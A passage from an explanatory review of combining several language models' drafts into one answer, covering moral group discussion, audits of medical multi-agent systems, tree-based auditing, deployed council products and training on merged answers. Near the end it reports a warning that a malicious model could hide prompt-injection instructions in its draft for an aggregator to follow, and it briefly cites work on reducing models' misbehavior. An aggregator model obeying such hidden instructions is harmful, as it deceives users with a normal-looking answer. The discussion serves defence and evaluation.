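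These results don't fully match the utilitarian shift. Single models in this experiment tended to reject harming people for the greater good, so moving towards the nearer end of the scale would make them reject it more strongly. Also, when Erisken and colleagues reversed both the statement and the answer scale, which should have left the scores unchanged, most models' scores on harm changed a lot, and some crossed the neutral point. Both experiments found that group discussion changes moral ratings, but the direction may depend on the models and the wording.

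Todorov, Müller and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, compared models' verdicts with human preferences. Five models considered 1,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. They voted privately, then debated for up to five rounds, and agreed unanimously on 94.7% of the dilemmas. The researchers measured how strongly features such as age or species affected the choice of whom to save, and compared the results with the preferences of millions of people. The average distance from human preferences was 0.209 for the pooled private votes and 0.315 for the final decisions after debate. Todorov and colleagues attribute the increase to debate, which they think reduced graded preferences to simple rules such as "always save humans".

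Part of the increase probably has a simpler cause, which is that a group decision can't record a split among the models the way pooled votes can. If four of the five models would always save the human and one would always save the animal, 80% of the pooled votes favor humans. A single decision per dilemma favors humans 100% of the time, even if it comes from a plain majority vote with no debate.

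Comparing the models' individual votes before and after the debate is fairer, because both are single verdicts. On average, the votes moved only 0.036 further from human preferences, mostly because of Qwen, while Llama moved noticeably closer. So debate changed some models' verdicts, but much of the apparent hardening may come from reducing five votes to one. Merging answers and choosing one of them both have that effect if they return a single verdict without mentioning the split.

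### Why discussion is not the same as merging

In a discussion, a model reads the other models' views, revises its own and sees their revisions. It may also be instructed to reach agreement. An aggregator that merges drafts in one pass works from drafts that don't change, and it has no earlier answer to defend or abandon unless it wrote one of them. Its instructions also differ, and may ask for balance rather than agreement. A model could therefore become more extreme in a discussion and more cautious as an aggregator.

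Mixture-of-agents falls between the two, because its second layer resembles one round of discussion without the debate. The group experiments are more relevant to that design than to a single merge, but none tested it.

Maryanskyy's comparison of merging and choosing included six ethics and policy tasks, but it measured which answers judges preferred, not how much the answers hedged. A direct test would take a set of draft answers to moral questions, merge them, and separately choose one from the same set. People who don't know which method produced each answer would then record its verdict, how firm the verdict is and any reasons for doubt the answer gives.

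The most informative cases would be those where every draft gives the same verdict for good reasons. Since there would be no disagreement to report, a weaker verdict in the merged answer would count as hedging unless the aggregator had found a new reason for doubt. The same aggregator should also rewrite single drafts as a control, because it might soften any moral text it rewrites. If it weakened verdicts equally often in both conditions, the cause would be the rewriting rather than the merging.

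## Is a merged answer harder to audit than a chosen one?

A merged answer is usually harder to audit than a chosen one, because it doesn't match any stored draft and may come with no record of how the aggregator wrote it. Saving the drafts and the aggregator's notes solves much of this problem. A merged answer can be easier to audit in one respect, because the aggregator's output can include reasons for leaving something out, while many choosers return only a score.

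### Four things an auditor needs to know

Suppose a worker asks the system whether to report a colleague for skipping safety checks. The system advises against it, the worker follows the advice, and someone gets hurt. An auditor would then ask where each claim in the advice came from, how the system altered that claim, what the system dropped and why, and whether the same process would give the same advice again.

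The table applies only if the system stored all the drafts. If it kept only the final answer, an auditor can answer almost none of these questions for any method.

| Audit question | Choosing | One-step merging | Merging with saved notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did each claim come from? | The chosen draft | Only a later comparison with the drafts can show this, and it may miss paraphrases | The notes may name the draft, and the auditor can check it |
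| How did the system alter it? | It didn't | The auditor can find changes of wording, but not the reasons for them | Comparing drafts, notes and answer shows at which step each change happened |
| What did it drop, and why? | Everything found only in the other drafts, because of a score or a verdict | The auditor can find the omissions, but not the reasons | The notes can give reasons, which may or may not be the real ones |
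| Can the auditor reproduce the result? | Often, by scoring the stored drafts again | The wording will probably change, and the verdict might | The auditor can rerun each step separately |

A choice is easiest to reproduce when a reward model makes it, because the model computes a score for each draft without random sampling. An aggregator writes hundreds of tokens, and its output can diverge from the first run at any of them. To repeat a merge, an auditor needs the drafts in their original order, the instructions, the sampling settings and the exact model version. The version can be hard to establish. Wu and colleagues' Council experiment, for example, has two version labels for Grok.

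### What each method can explain

If the system returns draft 2, which advised the worker to try a private talk first, any reasoning trace stored with it comes from the same attempt, so the auditor can read how the model weighed the talk against a report. But the trace can't show why the system chose draft 2 over draft 1, which recommended a report. A scorer might have given draft 2 a 0.71 and draft 1 a 0.68, and the auditor couldn't tell from those scores whether the difference reflected the argument, the tone or the length.

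A merged answer has a different weakness, which is that its stated reason may have played no part in reaching the verdict. Suppose the aggregator tells the worker not to report because a report would damage trust within the team, a reason that appears in none of the drafts. The reason may be good, but the aggregator could have adopted the two-to-one majority verdict first and then generated a reason to support it.

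On the other hand, an aggregator can report to the worker that the drafts disagreed, and why. No single draft could do that, because the model that wrote it had no access to the others. Whether a merged answer mentions the disagreement depends on the aggregator's instructions, and some prompts forbid any mention of the drafts.

### What an audit of medical systems found

A large medical study, *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), examined what goes wrong between the drafts and the final answer. It covered six systems in which several copies of one model act as a team of doctors.

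| System | How it reaches an answer |
|---|---|
| ColaCare | Specialists answer, a lead model merges their views, the specialists review the result and a decision-maker rules, with further rounds if they disagree |
| MedAgents | Much the same, but the system picks specialties to suit the case |
| MAC | General doctors discuss the case until a supervisor finds a consensus |
| MDAgents | One model handles easy cases, a panel of specialists handles harder ones, and several teams handle the hardest |
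| HealthcareAgent | One doctor analyzes the case, reviewers check ethics, emergencies and errors, and a final model combines their comments |
| ReConcile | General doctors read one another's answers and revise their own, then vote, with more weight for confident votes |

The questions were multiple-choice and came from six datasets. Three are text-only: US medical licensing questions (MedQA), questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA) and harder specialist questions (MedXpertQA). The other three have questions about pathology images (PathVQA) or scans such as X-rays (VQA-RAD and SLAKE). Zhu and colleagues took 100 questions from each dataset and ran every system with four different models, which gave 14,400 cases.

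Teamwork did not reliably improve accuracy. In the 144 comparisons between a team and the same model working alone, the team did better in 57, worse in 70 and equally well in 17.

To find out why, the researchers first developed a list of failures from 3,600 separate logs. GPT-5.2 labeled errors in 720 of them, and two clinicians sorted the labels into ten types. Gemini 3 Flash then checked for each type at fixed points in all 14,400 cases, without interfering. Each rate below is the share of cases in which the failure occurred at least once, counting only cases checked for it.

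| Failure | Share of audited cases (%) |
|---|---|
| A model repeats an earlier view without rechecking the evidence | 98.42 |
| A specialist's reasoning contains nothing specific to the specialty | 42.73 |
| The final steps trust a role or a style of writing instead of checking the evidence | 28.76 |
| The system recruits the wrong specialty | 22.71 |
| The merging or deciding model changes its view between rounds without new evidence | 18.53 |
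| A model invents or misreads a fact about the case | 16.63 |
| The discussion leaves a direct conflict unresolved | 9.33 |
| The final steps ignore contradictions between the supporting reasons | 5.48 |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11 |
| A model ignores the image or evades the question | 4.59 |

The second-to-last failure, which the paper calls minority suppression, is the closest to losing a correct point that only one answer makes. In one case, the question was whether a brain scan showed enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. The model playing the radiologist correctly answered yes, while the cardiologist and the internist answered no. The merging model noted the disagreement and the relevance of imaging expertise, but it answered no because two of the three had.

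The 5.11% rate understates how often a correct minority is suppressed when there is one, because many of the 10,056 cases had no correct minority. The paper doesn't report a separate rate for the cases that had one.

The merging model can also make the opposite mistake and defer to authority. In another case, two specialists gave the same answer about a pelvic scan, but the merging model adopted a different answer from the model labeled "Radiology". All the doctors in these systems run on the same model, so the label adds none of the training or experience that often justifies trusting a human radiologist on a scan. Yet trusting the radiologist would have given the right answer about the ventricles, so neither role labels nor vote counts can replace checking the image.

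How often this failure occurred varied greatly between models. On text questions, it occurred in 3.1% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 34.0% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. On images, the rate for GLM-4.6V reached 64.4%.

A shared answer can conceal contradictory reasons, as the theory of judgment aggregation would suggest. On a question about esophageal cancer, three specialists picked the same wrong option but used incompatible rules for which lymph nodes count as distant. The merging model's output described all three as agreeing and their conflict as a difference in terminology.

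The paper also reports that these failures become more common with each round of merging. Deference rose from 35.3% in the first round to 68.8% in the third, and neglect of contradictions rose from 3.4% to 69.8%. But the first round had 4,802 merges, while only 310 cases went on to a second round and 96 to a third. Cases generally continued because the doctors still disagreed, so the later rounds contain the hardest cases, which may explain the rise better than the extra merging does.

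The rates are also probably too high. Clinicians reviewed 20 flagged examples of each failure and rejected 6 for minority suppression and 7 for deference. Scaling the rates down to match gives about 3.6% and 19%, but these estimates are rough because the samples were so small. The clinicians agreed with one another least on the three failures of merging and deciding just described. Gemini had the lowest rate of minority suppression on both text and images, but the auditor was the same model, so this could reflect either better performance or bias.

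ReConcile has no score for minority suppression, deference or neglected contradictions, but this doesn't mean that it avoided these failures. Its last step adds up votes and writes no explanation, so the auditor had no text to check for a dropped argument or misplaced trust. A vote can still override a correct minority, and anyone with the correct answers could count how often it does. Any aggregator that returns only an answer may likewise look better in an audit than one that explains itself, because an explanation gives the auditor more errors to find.

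The study did not include a system that chooses one draft with a scorer, so it can't show that merging fails more often than choosing. Its questions also had short, fixed answers. Merging several pages of advice would give a system more chances to drop or distort something, but also more room to report a disagreement.

### Checking only where the drafts disagree

A chooser doesn't have to return a bare score. The method in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* picks an existing answer but also identifies the steps on which the choice depended:

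1. Split every draft's reasoning trace into short steps.
2. Arrange the steps in a tree. Steps with nearly the same meaning share a branch, and a new branch starts where a draft does something different.
3. At each fork, give an auditor model the reasoning that the drafts share and the next few steps on each branch.
4. Have the auditor pick a branch by checking the facts, logic, assumptions and limits set by the question.
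5. Follow that branch to the next fork, and repeat until an answer remains. The system can keep several branches open and compare their answers at the end.

One of the paper's examples is a pizza order for six friends, who each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight. One draft added the two kinds of slices together too early and could no longer convert them into pizzas. Another counted Kate as a seventh eater. The auditor rejected each of these drafts at the step where it went wrong and followed the third, which correctly ordered three pizzas of each kind.

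In tests, the method replaced only the last step of four systems in which models discuss or divide up a problem. Over four sets of questions, mostly mathematics, it was right about 3.2 percentage points more often than a majority vote. On average, an LLM judge that read the full traces did no better than the vote.

The difference between the tree method and the judge was greatest on GSM8K's school mathematics problems when only a minority of drafts were right. The tree method recovered the right answer in 65.4% of these cases and the judge in 6.7%. When the majority was right, the tree method kept the right answer 97.3% of the time and the judge 89.6%. On harder competition problems with a correct minority, the tree method scored 81.8% and the judge 72.7%. Those percentages are consistent with nine and eight correct answers out of 11, so the gap would be a single problem and means little.

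The researchers also trained the auditor on forks where one branch led to the right answer and another to a wrong one, and balanced the examples so that a branch's popularity did not predict whether it was right. Two further tests on factual questions separate the effect of this training from the effect of the tree.

| Method, three drafts per question | MuSiQue, correct (%) | TriviaQA, correct (%) |
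|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.79 | 59.87 |
| LLM judge | 30.45 | 58.53 |
| Tree, untrained auditor | 32.31 | 60.93 |
| Tree, trained auditor | 34.17 | 63.37 |

The fairest comparison is between the judge and the untrained auditor, where the tree added about two points. Training the auditor added roughly two more. All the models were small by current standards, and with the strongest, the gain over voting on GSM8K fell below one point.

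The method is attractive for auditing because the final answer keeps its own trace and the losing drafts have an identifiable point of failure. It also uses fewer tokens than the judge, 973 per question against 1,762, because the auditor model processes only the text around each fork. But it does less well on reproducibility. Shuffling the order of the branches changed 11.9% of the decisions on MuSiQue and 6.1% on TriviaQA, although accuracy stayed within a point. An auditor who reruns a single disputed case could therefore get a different answer, even though average performance is stable.

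Like any method that chooses among drafts, this one can't give a correct answer when every draft is wrong, which was the case for 83% of the vote's errors on MuSiQue. The paper also warns that such a structured process may look more reliable than a vote and lead users to trust it too much.

### What deployed systems show

Zhu and colleagues recommend that a medical system show its evidence, how the votes split, the dissenters' reasons, any changes between rounds and any unresolved contradictions. Products in 2026 offer some of this.

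Perplexity's Model Council shows users where its models disagree. At launch it ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, according to AiNews' *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*. Product Hunt's launch listing, *Model Council in Perplexity*, advertises a merged answer that highlights "consensus and conflicts". Gend's *Perplexity Model Council* (2026) describes a table of where the models agree, where they differ and what each contributes alone. Users can also inspect the individual responses side by side, according to a description that Perplexity's own service wrote for Barry (2026), who posted it in *Model Council*.

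These feature descriptions are mostly promotional or second-hand, and they include no test of how complete the list of conflicts is. The esophageal cancer case is a reason for caution, because the merging model turned a real conflict into an agreement. A user who can open the original responses can catch such an error, but only by doing the reading that the merged answer was supposed to save.

Code review suits this kind of display because a programmer can test a disputed point. *The Star Chamber*, a tool described on Mozilla.ai's blog, sends code to models from several providers and shows the developer where the models agree, where they disagree and which points come from only one model.

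vLLM, a project that makes software for running language models, keeps a more technical record. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* describes a feature, also called Fusion, with the same stages as OpenRouter's product: a panel, a judge model that analyzes the panel's answers, and a final call that writes one answer from the analysis. According to vLLM, the response can include:

- each panel model's answer
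- which models took part, and which failed
- the total number of tokens used
- the judge's raw text, if the software can't read it in the expected format.

An operator can set the system to carry on when a panel model fails, so an answer that seems to rest on three models may rest on two. Only the record of failures would show this. The record also makes any outside action easier to trace, because panel models work with text alone and only the final call can request a tool such as web search.

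vLLM contrasts this with hosted services, which it says hide most of these details. But the record is chiefly for the operator, who decides what to pass on, so the person who asked the question may still see only the final answer. The list also doesn't link each sentence of the answer to a draft. An auditor would have to reconstruct those links, perhaps with text matching like that of Khairi and colleagues. The post reports no test of whether the final answer follows the judge's analysis, though vLLM plans to add diagnostics for disagreement, missing coverage and the judge's behavior.

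### Are saved notes a faithful record?

Notes can misdescribe the drafts, or describe them correctly but give reasons that had no effect on the answer.

An auditor who has the original drafts can detect the first failure by reading them. In the medical cases, the note about the ventricles correctly recorded the radiologist's dissent, but the note about the lymph nodes wrongly recorded an agreement. Zhu and colleagues picked their examples to illustrate particular failures, so these two cases show that both outcomes occur, but not how often notes are accurate.

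The second failure is harder to detect, because a plausible reason looks the same whether or not it affected the answer. The note about the ventricles gave the vote count as the reason for the verdict. That may be true, and a model had little reason to invent something so unflattering. In a more troubling case, the question was whether a study had found a "July effect" in cancer surgery, meaning worse results in the month when new trainee doctors start work. Only blood-related complications remained higher in July after statistical adjustment. The merging model treated this as enough for a yes in the first round, then cited it for a maybe in the second without explaining the change. The correct answer was no. Since the same finding accompanied two different verdicts, it can't fully explain either.

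How much an auditor can learn from the notes also depends on how the system uses them. In the Council design, the writer sees the analyst's notes but not the drafts, so the drafts can influence the answer only through text that an auditor can read. In Fusion-of-N, the aggregator writes its comparison first but can still see the drafts when it writes the answer, so it may use something that the comparison doesn't mention. An auditor can learn even less from notes that a model writes after the answer, because they can't have influenced it. Even in the Council design, the writer can add its own knowledge or ignore an instruction, and an auditor can't tell from the notes why the analyst kept one point and left out another.

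Zhu and colleagues observed their systems without altering them, so their cases can't settle whether the reasons stated in the notes had any effect. Testing that would require changing the notes. A researcher could save the notes for a question, delete or reverse one of the reasons, and have the writer produce the answer several times from each version, since the wording and perhaps the verdict will vary anyway. If the advice stays the same after the researcher removes its stated reason, the writer probably didn't depend on that reason. If the advice changes, the reason affected what the writer produced, but the analyst may still have had some other basis for putting it in the notes.

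## What changes when merged answers are used as training data?

A developer can train a model to imitate merged answers, or can use each one in place of a known correct answer and reward the model when its own attempts agree with it. Either way, a flaw in a merged answer that would have reached one user can spread to everyone who uses the trained model. Both methods have mostly raised scores in experiments, though imitation has helped small models very little.

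### Imitating merged answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given text by making each token of it more probable. Khairi and colleagues used it to train two copies of a 111-billion-parameter model, with the same prompts and answers from the same five teacher models. One copy learned from answers that a reward model had chosen, and the other from answers that Command A had merged.

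| Test | Before training | Trained on chosen answers | Trained on merged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | 22.8 | 43.8 | 46.3 |
| Translation score | 82.0 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| Geography questions correct (%) | 47.2 | 52.4 | 54.2 |
| School mathematics correct (%) | 85.2 | 90.5 | 89.2 |

The last two rows come from a longer training run that added reasoning problems. On the open-ended prompts in the first row, most of the improvement came from training on the teachers' answers, whether chosen or merged. Training on chosen answers raised the win rate by 21 points, and training on merged answers instead raised it by another 2.5. The model trained on merged answers had the higher win rate in all 11 languages, by margins ranging from 0.2 points in Japanese to 5.3 in English.

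That lead disappeared when GPT-4o compared the two trained models directly. It preferred the model trained on chosen answers in nine of the 11 languages, by an average of about 51% to 49%. A judge's preferences can be inconsistent across pairings, so both results can be true. But they give little reason to expect users to prefer the merged-data model.

A smaller, 7-billion-parameter model did worse on open-ended prompts when trained on merged answers than when trained on chosen ones. Its win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17.1% with merged answers and 17.8% with chosen ones. When GPT-4o compared the two versions directly, it picked the one trained on chosen answers more often in every language, by about 54% to 44% on average. Training on merged answers still gave slightly better translations. The small model had not previously been trained to follow instructions, and Khairi and colleagues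 suspect that it needed different training settings.

The geography questions show that most of an improvement in training data can fail to carry over to the trained model. Merging beat choosing by almost nine points in the training data, but the two trained models were less than two points apart on new questions. About four in ten of the merged texts contained a wrong answer. Even so, the model trained on them scored higher than the aggregator, Command A (50.7%), so it was not limited by the aggregator's own knowledge.

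### Rewarding attempts that agree with a merged answer

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, use merged answers as a standard to meet, so that a model can improve without any answers written by people. Each training step works like this:

1. The current model answers a question eight times.
2. A frozen copy of the model, saved before training began, merges the eight attempts into a reference answer.
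3. The system rewards each attempt for agreeing with the reference.
4. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely, and the others less likely.

In mathematics, an attempt earns a reward of one if its final answer matches the reference and zero if it doesn't. Health advice has no single right wording, so the frozen copy turns the reference into a rubric, a list of at least five yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4o then checks every attempt against the list. If the rubric has n criteria, the reward for attempt o is

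$$R(o) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(o \text{ meets criterion } j).$$

The paper's example is a question about mild high blood pressure. The answer should acknowledge the symptoms, suggest lifestyle changes, recommend seeing a health professional, avoid a definitive diagnosis and have a suitable tone. An attempt that meets four of these five criteria scores 0.8. If the eight attempts average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, that attempt is one standard deviation above average, and training makes it more likely.

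Jayalath and colleagues tested the method on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The scores below are out of one.

| Model and test | Before training | Untrained model, eight attempts merged | After training, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 3 4B, HealthBench | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
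| Llama 3.1 8B, HealthBench | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MATH-500 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 3 4B, MATH-500 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

One answer from a trained model did at least as well as nine calls to the untrained one in every row, although in a separate comparison untrained Qwen reached 0.86 on MATH-500 by merging answers. The models were also trained on the same 500 mathematics problems used to test them, though without the solutions. The HealthBench scores come from conversations kept out of training, but GPT-4o both gave the rewards and graded the test, so the models may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly.

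Merging accounts for only some of the improvement. When the frozen copy wrote its rubrics from the question alone, Llama's HealthBench score still rose from 0.29 to 0.34. With the merged answer, it rose to 0.38. Using whichever of the eight attempts was most probable under the model as the reference gave 0.33. In mathematics, rewarding agreement with a majority vote gave Llama 0.53, compared with 0.56 for merging, and each score has a standard error of 0.02.

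To compare imitation with rewards, the same experiment also trained the models to imitate merged answers. Gemma then scored 0.37 on HealthBench, Qwen 0.39 and Llama 0.28, and only Gemma improved on its starting score. This fits the poor result of the 7-billion-parameter model, but here each model imitated merged versions of its own attempts, so it had no stronger teacher to learn from.

### When the merged reference overrules the attempts

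Using a merged answer as the training reference can reward an answer that most of the attempts did not give. On MATH-500, the merged answer differed from the majority's on 4.8% of problems for Qwen, and it was right in 86% of those cases. For Gemma, the figures were 7.4% and 82%. The Gemma figures imply that merging should beat majority voting by at least 4.7 points, but Jayalath and colleagues found a lead of only one point in a separate comparison. This discrepancy may be noise, but it makes the high success rate less certain.

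On about 1% of problems, the merged answer was right although all eight attempts were wrong. One such problem defines F(z) = (z + i)/(z − i), starts from z₀ = 1/137 + i, and asks for the result of applying F 2,002 times. Applying F three times returns the starting value, and 2,002 is one more than a multiple of three, so the answer is the same as after one step:

$$z_1 = \frac{\tfrac{1}{137} + 2i}{\tfrac{1}{137}} = 1 + 274i.$$

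All of Gemma's attempts contained calculation errors, and two had errors in this division. The merged answer identified the errors and gave 1 + 274i.

The aggregator's prompt contained the attempts but not the question, so it had less opportunity than usual to solve such problems afresh, though it could still infer much of the question from the attempts. In another check, Qwen's accuracy was 0.79 for a single attempt, 0.80 when it rewrote that attempt, and 0.85 when it merged eight. A second try at the problem therefore explains little of the gain, at least for Qwen.

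### What the Thomson developers merged

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work by further training the open model Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers used merging only on some tests of the finished model. The model wrote three drafts, and a fourth call merged them. Score gains ranged from 1.4 points on factual accuracy to 8.8 points on a tax test.

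In their experiments on open-ended tasks, merging closed about 40% of the gap between an average draft and the best one, while using a reward model to choose one draft closed about 15%. In the formula from Maryanskyy's team, merging therefore had a skill of about 0.4, well above the zero they assumed.

Training and merging partly substituted for each other. On average across four groups of tests, merging raised the original Qwen model's score by 6.1 points, to 71.2. Thomson scored 71.9 with a single answer, and merging added only two points.

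Chen and colleagues produced their training texts by choosing and rewriting answers. For much of the data, several models answered a question, a judge compared the answers in pairs, and the top-ranked one became the preferred text. To change the model's values on contested topics, they had three open models rewrite answers to fit a written constitution. A judge then discarded rewrites that were out of date, refused to answer, changed the subject or stayed vague. They use the term "model merging" for one stage of training, but this means averaging the numerical weights of two models, not combining their answers.

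If a developer used their prompts for merging drafts to produce training data, the dataset would pair each question with a finished answer but contain no record of what the aggregator changed or dropped. The prompts tell the aggregator not to refer to the drafts and to return only the merged text, so any comparison stays in the reasoning trace. That is reasonable for an answer to a user, and also for a training text, since a model that learned to write "the second draft is right" would mention drafts that didn't exist. The prompt that Khairi and colleagues used asks for a written comparison before the answer, and a developer could save that comparison separately.

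Even complete records would cover only the training set. An auditor could trace a sentence in a training text to Qwen's draft, but that wouldn't show whether the sentence influenced the trained model's later answers to users.

### Could a hedge become a habit?

If an aggregator tends to end its moral answers with "only you can decide", even when the drafts gave a verdict, that ending could recur thousands of times in a merged dataset, because the aggregator writes every text. A dataset of drafts chosen by a reward model would instead mix the habits of several teacher models. The difference may be modest in practice, because Command A, the aggregator, copied most of its merged wording from the drafts, and the reward model often chose Command A's own drafts.

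Small differences in the merging prompt could also have large effects at this scale. In *Compute as Teacher*, the aggregator's prompt for health questions includes instructions to "identify common themes, reconcile differences" and preserve all key insights. The mathematics prompt also includes an instruction to highlight and address contradictory insights where possible, which health and moral advice arguably need more than mathematics does.

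Training with rewards could spread a hedge even if the model never imitates a merged answer. In the blood pressure example, "avoids a definitive diagnosis" is a sensible criterion, because a chatbot can't examine the patient. But if a merged answer about the friend's dull novel left the decision to the user, the rubric could include "leaves the decision to the user". Every attempt that gave a clear verdict would then lose marks, however good its reasons.

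There is some evidence that training a model on advice can affect more than the advice it gives. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehavior to about zero on a separate test of fictional dilemmas. The quality of moral advice in training data may therefore matter for conduct as well. Extending this result to merged texts is an inference, because showing that good advice improved conduct doesn't prove that vague advice would make it worse.

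Merging might even make a model's values more consistent. Suppose the five teachers disagree about kind lies, and the training set has many questions about them. A chooser could pick a text that accepts the lie for one question and a text that condemns it for a similar one. Betz and Richardson showed with simulated societies that a model can learn inconsistent views from authors who are each consistent. An aggregator would remove some of that conflict if it applied one standard throughout, but would reintroduce it if its verdict depended on the order of the drafts. Khairi's and Jayalath's teams measured the quality and accuracy of answers in their training experiments but did not compare the models' moral verdicts across similar cases, so their results don't show whether merging makes values more consistent.

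Training on merged answers could also reduce dissent. The Council system that Wu and colleagues tested kept only about half of the good points that appeared in just one draft, so the other half would be missing from the training data. Jayalath and colleagues found that a model's attempts grew more alike as reward training went on, until merging them added almost nothing. They treat this as a limit on further learning, but it also means that later drafts would probably contain fewer points that the others lack.

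Khairi and colleagues warn that merging drafts may be more vulnerable to prompt injection than choosing one. A malicious teacher could hide instructions in its draft for the model that reads it. A model that chooses among drafts can reject that draft entirely, but an aggregator might follow the instructions while writing an answer that looks normal. Khairi and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest filtering out unsafe drafts before the aggregator reads them.

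A filter like the one for Thomson's rewrites could remove merged answers that are plainly evasive. It would be less likely to catch an answer that sounds reasonable but is weaker than the drafts it was made from. To catch such answers, the judge would have to compare each merged answer with its drafts before training, so the developer would need to keep the drafts.
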